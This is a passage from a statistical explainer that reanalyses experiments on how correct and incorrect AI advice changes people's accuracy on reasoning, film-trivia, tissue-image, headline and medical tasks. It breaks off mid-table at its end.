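The 359 participants came to a university laboratory and answered seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The answer is five cents, but most people first think of ten. Shaw and Nave used adapted problems, which helps because many people have already seen the originals.

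The researchers randomly assigned 121 people to work alone and 238 to work with ChatGPT built into the survey page. People in the AI arm could use the chatbot as much as they liked, or not at all. On each problem, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue for either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. Each problem was therefore AI-right or AI-wrong for a given person before that person typed anything, and the label applies even if the person never opened the chatbot.

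| | People | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided arm | 121 | 847 | 45.8% |
| AI arm, chatbot right | 238 | about 833 | 71.0% |
| AI arm, chatbot wrong | the same 238 | about 833 | 31.5% |

*G* = 71.0 − 45.8 = 25.2 points

*L* = 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 points

Break-even accuracy = 14.3 / (25.2 + 14.3) = 36%

Someone who always copied the chatbot would need it to be right at least 45.8% of the time to do as well as the control group. The participants were somewhat selective about following it. They gained 25.2 of the 54.2 points that correct advice could have added (46%) and lost 14.3 of the 45.8 points that wrong advice could have taken away (31%).

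In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says the key finding is that people do worse with AI than without it when the AI is wrong. That is true for the items where the chatbot was wrong. But across all items, the AI arm got about 51% right, roughly 5 points more than the unaided arm, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. This gain could easily be due to chance, but it is hardly evidence that access to the chatbot did more harm than good.

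### Why the AI arm was twice as large

The experiment assigned two people to the AI arm for every one in the unaided arm. Because the AI arm's answers divide into two halves, this produces three sets of about 840 answers. The sets don't carry equal information, however, because the unaided answers come from only 121 people, and their average depends more on who happened to be in the group.

Splitting the 359 people equally would have made *G* and *L* slightly more precise, with standard errors of about 3.0 points instead of 3.2 (assuming a correlation of 0.2 between answers from the same person). But the 2:1 split gives more data on how people used the chatbot.

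### Odds ratios exaggerate the effect if read as percentages

Shaw and Nave report an odds ratio of 5.20 for correct advice and 0.37 for wrong advice, both relative to the group without AI. The odds of a right answer are the share right divided by the share wrong. The raw percentages give odds of 71.0/29.0 = 2.45 with correct advice and 45.8/54.2 = 0.85 without AI, a ratio of about 2.9. The same calculation for wrong advice gives a ratio of 0.54.

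The reported ratios are further from 1 because they come from a mixed-effects model, which allows each person to be better or worse than average and each problem to be easier or harder. Its odds ratios describe how advice changes the odds for a given person on a given problem. The raw ratios describe how it changes the odds for the whole group. These differ even when nothing has gone wrong, as an invented example shows:

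| | Without advice | With correct advice | Odds ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 10% | 50% | 9 | 40 points |
| Stronger half | 50% | 90% | 9 | 40 points |
| Everyone | 30% | 70% | 5.4 | 40 points |

The odds ratio is 9 for each person but 5.4 for the group as a whole. The gain in percentage points doesn't have this problem, because the average of the individual gains always equals the gain in the group average.

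Applying the reported odds ratios to the unaided arm's 45.8% gives the wrong percentages. An odds ratio of 5.20 would raise 45.8% to about 81%, a gain of 36 points, but the actual gain was 25. An odds ratio of 0.37 would lower it to about 24%, a loss of 22 points, but the actual loss was 14. People were 1.55 times as likely to be right (71.0/45.8), not five times as likely, as the 5.20 might suggest.

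The paper makes a similar mistake when it pools all three experiments and says that "Correct responding was over 16 times greater" with correct advice than with wrong advice. That figure compares the odds of a correct answer, as estimated by the statistical model, rather than the probability. In the first experiment, people were 2.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

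### Standard errors for answers that are not independent

The published standard errors are 1.7 points for the unaided arm's accuracy and 1.6 for each half of the AI arm's answers. The usual formula for independent answers gives the same numbers. For the unaided arm:

√(0.458 × 0.542 / 847) = 0.017, or 1.7 points

But the 847 answers came from 121 people, and people who solve one of these problems are more likely to solve the others. The design effect from the previous section corrects for this. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 2.2 in the unaided arm, where each person gave seven answers, and about 1.5 for each half of the AI arm's answers, where each person gave 3.5 on average.

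| Assumed correlation | Standard error of *G* or *L* | 95% interval for *G* | 95% interval for *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 21 to 30 | 10 to 19 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 19 to 31 | 8 to 21 |
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 18 to 33 | 7 to 22 |

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but it fits the paper's own tests reasonably well. Those tests come from the mixed-effects model, which accounts for the correlation between answers from the same person. The test statistic for the 25.2-point gain is 7.86, which implies a standard error of 3.2 points (25.2/7.86). The same calculation gives 2.9 points for the loss. The conclusion that the chatbot both helped and harmed is therefore safe, and only the error bars on the raw percentages are too short.

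The break-even accuracy is less certain than either effect. With a correlation of 0.2, its 95% interval runs from about 21% to 51%. An AI that is right 80% of the time would clearly help people on these problems if they relied on it to the same extent, but we can't tell from this experiment whether one that is right 40% of the time would.

### The effect of access and the effect of use

People opened the chatbot on 54.4% of AI-right items and 52.8% of AI-wrong items. The rates are similar, as expected, because people had to open the chatbot before they could judge its answer. *G* and *L* also include the trials where people didn't open it, on which its advice could have no effect. Because *G* and *L* compare people by the condition they were assigned to, they measure the effect of having a chatbot available.

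Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the business school's own summary, gets this wrong. It says that accuracy rose 25 points when participants consulted the AI and it was correct. The 25 points is an average over trials with and without a consultation, so the effect of each consultation was probably much larger. Dividing by the share of trials on which people used the chatbot gives an estimate:

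Gain per consultation = 25.2 / 0.544 = about 46 points

Loss per consultation = 14.3 / 0.528 = about 27 points

This adjustment assumes that an unopened chatbot has no effect. The assumption fails if people think less carefully because help is available, or if something they learned from the chatbot on one problem helps them with the next. Suppose having the chatbot available lowered accuracy by 2 points on the problems where people left it closed. The gain per consultation would then be about 48 points and the loss about 25. Modest violations matter little here because people used the chatbot often. If they had opened it on only 5% of trials, the same 2 points would have changed each estimate by 38 points.

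We can use the published figures to estimate roughly how accurate people were when they left the chatbot closed. On items where the AI was right, people opened the chatbot on about 54 of every 100 trials and then gave its answer 92.7% of the time, which makes about 50 right answers. The total was 71, so the other 21 came from the 46 trials on which people left it closed, an accuracy of about 45%. The unaided arm scored 45.8%. We would expect this match if an unopened chatbot had no effect and people opened it about equally often whether or not they would have been right alone. But two opposite effects could also have cancelled out. For example, people may have skipped the chatbot on problems they found easy, while its presence made them more careless.

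The adjusted figures apply only to the consultations people chose to make, so they don't predict the effect of showing the advice on every problem. The adjustment also makes the estimates less precise. With a correlation of 0.2, the 95% intervals extend about 12 points either side of 46 and 27. The break-even accuracy barely changes, because the gain and the loss are divided by almost the same number.

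### Following wrong advice is not the same as losing a right answer

Among people who opened the chatbot, 79.8% gave its answer when it was wrong, compared with 92.7% when it was right. The news article *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the first figure as people accepting wrong AI answers 80% of the time. But people did not open the chatbot on almost half of the AI-wrong items, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of those items (0.528 × 0.798).

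Even the 42% overstates the harm, because the net loss was only 14.3 points. Of every 100 people, 42 followed the wrong advice. If wrong advice never corrected an error, at least 28 of those 42 would have been wrong anyway. That is plausible, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people already tend to give to these problems.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, and their pooled analysis counts every case of following wrong advice as surrender. By that measure, people surrendered on 73.2% of the trials where they used the chatbot and it was wrong. But the measure would also count somebody who thinks carefully, arrives at ten cents and then sees the chatbot agree. It has the same weakness as the traditional view of reliance described at the beginning, which is based on people's final answers.

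Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 65.3 in the unaided arm and 77.0 in the AI arm. This comparison is also by assignment, so it includes people who hardly used the chatbot. Confidence rose by about 12 points and accuracy by about 5, though a confidence rating needn't exactly match the percentage of answers a person expects to get right.

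People whose chatbot was wrong more often were not significantly less confident. Confidence was an estimated 1.1 points lower for each additional wrong answer the chatbot gave, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points lower to 0.6 points higher. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every problem, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong.

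### One unaided answer per person

In the second and third experiments, every participant had access to the chatbot on all the problems except one, which Shaw and Nave placed at random in the sequence. The answers to that problem served as the baseline in place of an unaided arm.

This comparison is weaker than the first experiment's. Most people reached their unaided problem after working with the chatbot on others. They may have got used to having help and put less effort into the unaided one, which would make the baseline too low, the gain too large and the loss too small. The baseline also uses only one answer per person, so with about 230 people in a group, its standard error is about 3.3 points. The first experiment's control group had only 121 people, but they answered seven problems each, which brings the standard error down to 2.5 points with a correlation of 0.2 between answers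 from the same person.

The design compares people with themselves, and the baselines look reasonable. In the groups with no time limit or bonus, people got 46.9% and 42.4% of the unaided problems right, close to the 45.8% in the first experiment. A cleaner check would use only the people whose unaided problem came first, because they had not yet seen the chatbot. That would leave about one in seven participants, or roughly 65 in each experiment.

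The second experiment gave 485 people either unlimited time or 30 seconds for each problem. Time pressure lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the unaided problem and from 51.9% to 38.9% on problems with the chatbot available. The overall benefit of chatbot access was therefore about the same with the time limit (6 points) as without it (5 points).

### Why frequent users need their own baseline

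Shaw and Nave then compared people who used the chatbot at least twice with the baseline for all participants. Without a time limit, these frequent users answered 80.0% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Against the baseline of 46.9%, these are a gain of 33 points and a loss of 27, both larger than in the first experiment.

The researchers randomized whether the chatbot was right, but people decided for themselves how often to use it. Suppose frequent users would get 40% right alone and everyone else 50%, with equal numbers of each, so the baseline is 45%. If frequent users score 75% with correct advice and 25% with wrong advice, comparing them with the baseline gives a gain of 30 points and a loss of 20, whereas the true figures, measured from their own 40%, are 35 and 15.

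The frequent users trusted AI more than the others did and scored lower on a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking. The published test overstates the evidence for the second difference. It has about 2,400 degrees of freedom, but a test on 485 people can have at most 483. It evidently counted each person's questionnaire score about seven times, once for every problem. Correcting for that reduces the test statistic from 6.2 to about 2.3, which is still significant at the 5% level. A separate regression in the paper, which predicts chatbot use from the same questionnaire, finds no significant relationship (p = 0.101).

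Comparing frequent users with their own answers to the unaided problem would be better, but it could still exaggerate the loss. Someone who catches the chatbot in a mistake may stop using it and so not count as a frequent user. The remaining frequent users would then include a larger share of people who failed to notice its mistakes. The paper's graph of accuracy against chatbot use has the same weakness, although the text calls the pattern a "dose–response relationship".

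### Incentives increased overrides but may not have reduced the loss

The third experiment recruited 450 people online. One group worked under ordinary conditions. The other received $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. The paper reports accuracy in enough detail to calculate *G* and *L* for both groups.

| | Unaided | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | *G* | *L* | Break-even |
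|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 25.2 | 14.3 | 36% |
| Third, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 | 11.7 | 31% |
| Third, incentive and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 | 18.7 | 53% |

People with the incentive and feedback overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the times they consulted the chatbot, compared with 20.0% for the others. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduced cognitive surrender. Yet their net loss was larger, at 18.7 points compared with 11.7 for the others.

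Both results can be true because the incentive and feedback raised accuracy with wrong advice by about 15 points but raised unaided accuracy by about 22, so people had more right answers to lose. In both groups, people given wrong advice lost a little over a quarter of the right answers they would otherwise have given. The increase in *L* could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to 18 points. But the figures provide no evidence that the incentive and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, and a study that recorded only overrides would not have shown this.

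According to the paper's text, 238 people had the incentive and 212 did not. The standard errors and the overall baseline fit only if those numbers are swapped, and the caption of one graph also gives 212 for the incentive group. The mistake makes almost no difference to the results.

### An order for the analysis

1. Check in the chat logs that the AI gave the answers it was supposed to give. Keep everyone in the arm to which they were assigned, including people who never opened the chatbot.

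2. Calculate *G* and *L* in percentage points. A linear regression does this in one step if each answer scores 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

   Expected score = unaided accuracy + *G* × (AI arm and AI-right) − *L* × (AI arm and AI-wrong)

   Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

3. Calculate standard errors that treat each person's answers as a cluster, which most statistical software can do. Another way is to draw a new sample of whole people from the data thousands of times and see how much the results vary. This also gives an interval for the break-even accuracy.

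4. Repeat the comparison for each item. In the first experiment, each problem had about 120 unaided answers, 119 with correct advice and 119 with wrong advice, so the loss on a single problem has a 95% interval of about 12 points either side. That is too wide to rank the problems, but it could reveal that one or two of them produced most of the loss. If the true losses varied between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed in the previous section, the interval for the average loss on problems of this kind would run from roughly 2 to 27 points.

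5. Report how often people used the AI, separately for AI-right and AI-wrong items, and then the effect per consultation with the assumption behind it.

6. Leave odds ratios, rates of following advice and comparisons between kinds of user until last. State which of these comparisons rest on random assignment, and convert any odds ratio from a mixed-effects model into percentage points by averaging the model's predictions over all the people and items.

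## What experiments with wrong and mixed advice have found

In experiments with a control group, wrong advice has lowered accuracy by about 12 to 52 percentage points, and correct advice has raised it by 0 to 25. Much of this variation comes from how hard the tasks were and how the researchers produced the wrong advice, so no single figure describes the effect of AI advice in general.

### When people can say "I don't know"

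Scoring answers only as right or wrong leaves out people who decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments that gave people this option, with 3,132 participants in total. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer, and it was wrong almost every time.

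In the last three studies combined, excluding people who were paid for accuracy, participants without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with AI got 9.2%, so *L* was about 18 points. The third study shows what happened to the other answers. "I don't know" includes blank and nonsense responses.

| Third study, no payment for accuracy | Unaided | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 11% | −17 |
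| "I don't know" | 32% | 2% | −30 |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | +47 |

*L* is 17 points here, but wrong answers rose by 47. Most of the new wrong answers replaced an "I don't know", which *L* counts as no change because neither answer is right. That change can matter a lot in practice, because a doctor who would have ordered another test when unsure may start the wrong treatment when confidently wrong. In the second study, people with AI were also far more confident, at 75.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.6 without it.

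Leaving out the "I don't know" answers doesn't solve the problem. People without AI got 28 right out of every 68 questions they attempted (41%), and people with AI got 11 out of 98 (11%), an apparent drop of 30 points. But people without AI skipped the questions they found hardest, while people with AI attempted nearly everything. If the advice had only turned "I don't know" into wrong answers, without losing any right ones, people with AI would have got 28 out of 98 right (29%), and accuracy would still have appeared to fall by 12 points. Reporting right, wrong and "I don't know" answers as shares of all the questions asked is safer.

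### What payment for accuracy changed

In the last three studies, half of the participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the third study, participants paid this way who didn't have AI were right 27% of the time and declined 41%. Those with AI were right 16% of the time and declined 8%.

The payment rule combines all three outcomes in one number by giving each a value. By this rule, people without AI lost an average of half a cent per question, and people with AI lost six cents. Anyone could have avoided losing money by declining every question. About 60% of the difference came from wrong answers that replaced an "I don't know", and the rest from wrong answers that replaced right ones.

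Payment did reduce the harm from the advice. *L* fell from 18 points to 16 in the second study, from 17 to 11 in the third and from 20 to 13 in the fourth. The first of these reductions could easily be chance, but averaging all three, with more weight on the more precise estimates, gives a reduction of about 5 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 8. (One sentence in the paper attributes the improvement to people without AI, but the published figures show the opposite.)

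Shaw and Nave found no such reduction when they combined payment with feedback, because unaided people also did much better, so there were more right answers to lose. In the third and fourth film studies, unaided accuracy stayed at about 27% with payment. Extra effort can improve an answer to a reasoning problem, but it probably doesn't help much in recalling a film detail such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Paid participants could still rely less on the chatbot, and in the third study they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

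The fourth study displayed the advice next to every question instead of waiting for people to ask, which gives a rough check on the previous section's method of dividing an effect by the rate of use. Unpaid people in the third study asked for advice on 88% of the questions and lost 17 points, which implies a loss of about 19 points per consultation. The loss in the fourth study, where everyone saw the advice, was 20 points.

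### Why advice that is always wrong cannot show a gain

The film experiments measure *L* but not *G*, because they have almost no items on which the AI was right. We therefore can't calculate a break-even accuracy from them or tell whether access to a chatbot does more harm than good. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. People using those chatbots might well have gained overall.

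The researchers also point out that nobody knows whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much if the advice were usually correct. If they did, the change would often be an improvement, since replacing "I don't know" with a right answer corrects an error.

The answer key may have made the loss slightly larger. One question was what vehicle a character drives. The correct answer is a Toyota Aygo, but "a car" also counted as correct. The chatbot said she drives a Fiat 500, so anyone who would have written "a car" without the chatbot but copied its answer lost a question they would have gotten right.

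### When people hardly need the advice

Other experiments mix a few wrong recommendations with mostly correct ones. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to diagnose an invented disease from 60 images of tissue. The students judged whether each image contained more dark cells or more light ones. Half of the students also saw a label from a simulated AI for each image, which was right on 50 images and wrong on all ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

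On those ten images, students with the AI averaged 2.21 errors and those without it averaged 0.69. *L* is therefore about 15 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 23. A table in the paper gives slightly lower error rates, which would make *L* 13. As in the flight simulator, people made so few errors alone that nearly all of the loss must be induced errors.

Correct advice had even fewer errors to correct, because students without the AI were wrong less than 1% of the time on the other 50 images, so *G* was close to zero. Although the AI was right on 83% of the images, overall accuracy fell from about 98% without the AI to 96% with it. The researchers deliberately made the task easy so they could attribute errors to the AI. The experiment is good evidence that people will follow a label that contradicts what they can see, but a hospital would have little reason to buy an AI for a task its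 staff already do almost perfectly.

Vicente and Matute excluded anyone who misclassified more than half of the 60 images. Excluding people for poor performance can badly distort a comparison, as an earlier section explained. A student who always copied the AI would have made only ten errors, so this rule couldn't remove people for trusting it. But it could have removed more people from the unaided group. A student who swapped the two categories would get nearly everything wrong alone, whereas a student with AI advice might notice the mistake after seeing correct labels on 50 images.

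The exclusions made little difference. The researchers removed only two students, and one or both may have failed the practice test, which came before random assignment. Even if both were in the same group and got all ten misleading images wrong, *L* would be between 13 and 17 points.

### A baseline that earlier advice has spoiled

Two further experiments each used the same task with about 200 adults recruited online. *L* was 29 points in the first and 30 in the second, about twice the loss among the students.

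In the second experiment, everyone worked both with and without the AI, in random order. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image that the AI always got wrong.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who began with the AI kept making its mistake after the researchers switched it off. Comparing these people's aided and unaided answers gives a loss of only 4 points (37 − 33), because the advice still influenced their unaided answers. Comparing them with people who had not yet seen any advice gives a loss of 30 points. An experiment that tests each person with and without the AI can therefore miss most of the harm if the unaided answers come second and the AI's errors follow a pattern that people can learn.

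Working alone first didn't protect people either. Once they had the AI's advice, they made its mistake 37% of the time, the same rate as people who began with the advice. About 81% of all participants in this experiment said they had noticed the AI making errors.

### How much a warning helps

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used the same task to test whether warnings reduce the harm. In their first experiment, students misclassified 13% of the misleading images if they had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% if they had read neither. In the second, the error rate was 17% with a general warning that AI can be biased or mistaken, and about 30% without it.

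Neither experiment had a control group without AI, so the results can't show how much harm remained after a warning. The third experiment added one, whose members read the same general warning so that they would be equally careful. Of the experiment's 243 participants, those without AI misclassified 4% of the misleading images. Those with AI misclassified 32% if they had read the warning and 35% if they had not. *L* was therefore 28 percentage points with the warning and 31 without it.

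The 3-point difference has a 95% interval from about −9 to 15 points, so a warning may still help as much as it seemed to in the second experiment. But even a 15-point reduction would leave about half of the loss.

The researchers conclude that the warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistake after the AI was turned off. In that phase, the error rates were 24% for people who had used the AI without a warning, 15% for those who had used it with one, and 6% for the unaided group. Only the first group differed significantly from the unaided group. The difference between the two groups that had used the AI, which is what would show an effect of the warning, wasn't significant, so the evidence for the conclusion is suggestive at best.

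This experiment also found a small gain, with *G* about 2 points when averaged over all the images the AI got right. The AI was always right on one kind of image, which unaided people got wrong 13% of the time. With the AI's help, the error rate on these images fell to 5% among people who had read the warning and 3% among those who had not.

### Correct fact-checks that did not help

In the tissue experiments, correct advice helped little because people made few mistakes without it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that correct advice can also fail to help when people make many mistakes. They asked Americans about 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. *G* and *L* apply only to the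 participants who judged accuracy, because the sharing question has no right answer.

The fact-checks came from ChatGPT on 25 January 2023, when it ran on a version of GPT-3.5 that is no longer available. It often replied that it had no information about an event. The experiment therefore shows how people responded to this advice, but is weak evidence of how accurate a current chatbot would be.

One group saw no fact-checks, another saw a fact-check under every headline, and a third could click to see them. The table compares the first two groups using the researchers' regression, which adjusts for age and education.

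| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Headlines | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | +5 |
| False, called false | 18 | −3 |
| True, called false | 4 | −12 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1 |
| False, unsure | 2 | −10 |

On the 21 headlines that ChatGPT judged correctly, *G* was about −2 points, which could easily be chance. People without fact-checks seem to have believed roughly three in ten of the false headlines (a regression estimate for someone of average age and education), so there was room for improvement. On the four true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly called false, *L* was 12 points. If *G* really is zero or below, a more accurate chatbot would do less harm but bring no benefit, unless people also came to trust it more.

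*L* depends heavily on how researchers label hedged answers. *Beyond AI advice* counted "unsure" as incorrect in these data, which lowers *L* from 12 points to about 3.

Exclusions are a bigger concern here than in the tissue experiments. DeVerna and colleagues removed everyone who failed an attention check among the headlines, which was 63% of the group without fact-checks and 55% of the group that always saw them. They report no evidence of differential attrition. But if the check removed a larger share of the careless people from the control group, *G* would be too low and *L* too high, as in the earlier example of uneven dropout.

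Fact-checks written by people worked much better, improving accuracy by about 9 points. However, the researchers collected those data a year after the rest, at reviewers' request, so random assignment doesn't make that group comparable with the original control group.

The group that could choose whether to see the fact-checks shows why researchers should compare people by the group they were assigned to rather than by whether they opened the fact-checks. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who opened the fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not. When everyone saw the fact-checks, belief in those headlines rose by only about 3 points, which could be chance. The 29-point gap probably arose because people clicked more often on headlines they already found believable, and DeVerna and colleagues say that the comparison by clicks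 doesn't identify a causal effect. Overall, the group with the choice was about as accurate as the control group.

### A benefit that cannot be divided into gain and loss

An AI that reads lung scans improved medical trainees' overall accuracy. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, randomly assigned 336 trainees at a Chinese hospital to have the AI's help while learning, while diagnosing 30 scans, at both stages or at neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. Among trainees who had learned without AI, those who diagnosed with its help were right 75.5% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who diagnosed alone.

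With the AI, these trainees got 77.2% right when it was right and 66.7% right when it was wrong. Calculating *G* and *L* also requires the unaided group's accuracy on the same two sets of scans, but He and colleagues report this split only for the groups with AI. The overall benefit of 7.7 points does narrow the possibilities:

*G* = 9.2 + *L*/5

*G* was about 9 points if wrong advice did no net harm, and about 13 if *L* was 20 points. In either case, the AI was accurate enough to help. Separating the two effects would require only the unaided group's existing scores, split between the 25 scans and the other five.

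Learning with the AI made the trainees better at using it. They agreed with it 84.5% of the time when it was right, compared with 77.2% for trainees who had learned without it. The two groups rejected its wrong advice about equally often.

He and colleagues also report that learning with the AI helped trainees override wrong advice, but this result depends on an unusual cutoff. For that analysis, they counted the AI as calling a scan malignant only if it gave a probability of at least 95%, so a trainee who saw a probability of 80% and diagnosed cancer would count as having overridden the AI. Judging by the size of the published test, this cutoff raises the number of scans the AI got wrong from five to 13. The ordinary 50% cutoff better matches what the trainees saw, and with it there is no sign that they became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

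### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table includes the two experiments from earlier sections, by Shaw and Nave and by Skitka and colleagues. *G* and *L* are in percentage points.

| Experiment | Advice | Unaided, AI-right items | Unaided, AI-wrong items | *G* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film details, unpaid (Marcoccia and colleagues) | A chatbot's own errors, on questions chosen to cause them | none | 27.5% | none | 18 |
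| Tissue, students (Vicente and Matute) | Simulated, always wrong on one kind of image | over 99% | 93% | about 0 | 15 |
| Tissue, first online experiment (Vicente and Matute) | The same | over 99% | 94% | about 0 | 29 |
| Tissue, 2026, no warning (Vicente and Matute) | Simulated, always wrong on another kind of image | 97% | 96% | 2 | 31 |
| Headlines (DeVerna and colleagues) | Verdicts from a 2023 chatbot, leaving out "unsure" | about 70% | about 65% | −2 | 12 |
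| Lung scans (He and colleagues) | A diagnostic AI's own verdicts | 67.8% overall | 67.8% overall | 9.2 + *L*/5 | unknown |
| Reasoning problems (Shaw and Nave) | A chatbot instructed to be right or wrong | 45.8% | 45.8% | 25 | 14 |
| Flight simulator (Skitka and colleagues) | A scripted aid, sometimes silent or misleading | 82% | 99% | 13 | 52 |

Measured by *L*, the flight simulator's aid did by far the most harm. But the students using it could lose almost 99 points, while people answering the film questions could lose only 27.5. As a share of the right answers people would have given alone, the loss was largest with the film advice, at 67%, compared with 52% in the simulator.

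Even with shares, the comparison isn't fair, because people had different opportunities to follow or check the advice. Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chatbot on only about half of the problems, while the tissue labels were always on screen. The tissue participants could also check each label against the image, whereas the film participants had no film to check. The size of the loss also depended on who took part. The same tissue task and advice produced a loss of 15 points among students and 29 among adults online.

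The reasoning experiment is the only one in the table with a measured gain clearly larger than the loss. But the researchers decided what its chatbot would say and chose problems that people often get wrong, so the result doesn't show that this chatbot is the best adviser. To find out which of two kinds of advice does less harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one kind or the other and have them all answer the same items.

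## What the averages cannot say about individuals

Shaw and Nave's first experiment randomly varied whether a chatbot gave right or wrong answers to reasoning problems. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. The advice may have led people to replace a right answer with a wrong one in 14 of every 100 cases and corrected no errors, or it may have induced errors in 46 cases and corrected them in 32 others. Both possibilities fit the published averages, and a larger experiment of the same kind could not show which one occurred.

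Each person works either with AI or without it, so researchers never see both of a person's answers. They want to know four shares: right either way, corrected errors, induced errors and wrong either way. The accuracy of each group gives one equation, and the shares must add up to 100%, which gives a third. Three equations are too few to determine four unknown shares.

### Two populations with the same averages

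In the Canberra example, 65% of people answer correctly alone and 40% do after reading "Sydney". Here are two invented towns of 100 people each that fit these percentages.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Right either way | 40 | 5 |
| Corrected error | 0 | 35 |
| Induced error | 25 | 60 |
| Wrong either way | 35 | 0 |
| **Right without the AI** | **65** | **65** |
| **Right with the AI** | **40** | **40** |

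The advice harms 25 people in Town A and 60 in Town B. Town B is far-fetched, since being told Sydney would have to lead 35 people to answer Canberra, but the averages don't rule it out. Any number of induced errors between 25 and 60 is also possible. Each extra induced error needs one extra corrected error to keep the averages the same, and 60 is the limit because Town B has nobody left who would be wrong both with and without the advice.

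*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that even unlimited data from a randomized experiment is not enough to determine the share of people a treatment harms, except in special cases where everyone of a given type gets the same result in one of the arms. The misleading events in the flight simulator came close to such a case, because the unaided students got almost all of them right.

An average that stays the same can also hide harm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance decided whether a judge saw a recommendation from a risk-assessment formula. The formula recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were wrong, but the judge agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more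 often when it was shown, so it probably changed at least 5.6% of decisions. With only two options, every changed decision either corrects an error or induces one. If the error rate really stayed the same, the recommendations corrected at least 2.8% of decisions and induced errors in at least another 2.8%. This may matter to the defendants affected by those errors, even if the county only needs to know whether the formula makes its judges more accurate overall.

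### How many errors the advice could have induced

Advice induces an error only if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the AI. The share of induced errors therefore can't exceed the share of people who are right without the AI or the share who are wrong with it, and it can't be smaller than any fall in accuracy. The share of corrected errors equals the share of induced errors plus the change in accuracy.

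Applied to the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, these rules give the following limits, as shares of all answers.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| Right with the AI | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Corrected errors | 25.2% to 54.2% | 0 to 31.5% |
| Induced errors | 0 to 29.0% | 14.3% to 45.8% |

In each column, the upper limits occur together, and so do the lower limits. Correct advice could have corrected 54.2% of answers only if it also spoiled 29.0%, and if it spoiled none, it corrected 25.2%. The table treats the published averages as exact, but the 14.3% is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the true ranges are somewhat wider.

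### Whether the AI caused one particular error

When the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it got 68.5% of the problems wrong. Between 14.3 and 45.8 of those 68.5 percentage points were induced errors. The chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer would have been right without the chatbot is therefore between 21% and 67%. Tian and Pearl call this chance the probability of necessity.

Civil courts often ask whether something more likely than not caused a harm. The experiment isn't enough to determine this for these errors, because the range for the probability that the chatbot caused one includes 50%. It would be wrong to blame the chatbot for an error just because the person followed its wrong advice, or to excuse it just because many people make the same mistake alone.

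The answer can be much clearer on easier tasks. In the 2026 tissue experiment by Vicente and Matute, people misclassified 4% of the misleading images when working alone and 35% when using the AI without a warning. The AI therefore induced at least 31 of those 35 percentage points, or about 89% of the mistakes made with it.

Details of the error also help show whether the chatbot caused it. If the person never opened the chatbot on that problem, its wrong answer can hardly have caused theirs. If they repeated a peculiar mistake, such as the chatbot's claim that a film character drives a Fiat 500, they almost certainly copied it, but without the chatbot they might have guessed a Mini and still been wrong.

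### What separate results for each item add

Suppose the AI is right on two items. Its advice raises accuracy from 20% to 60% on the first and lowers it from 80% to 60% on the second. The advice must have induced errors in at least 20% of answers to the second item, or 10% of all answers to the two items. The average hides these errors because it rises from 50% to 60%.

| | Induced errors | Corrected errors |
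|---|---|---|
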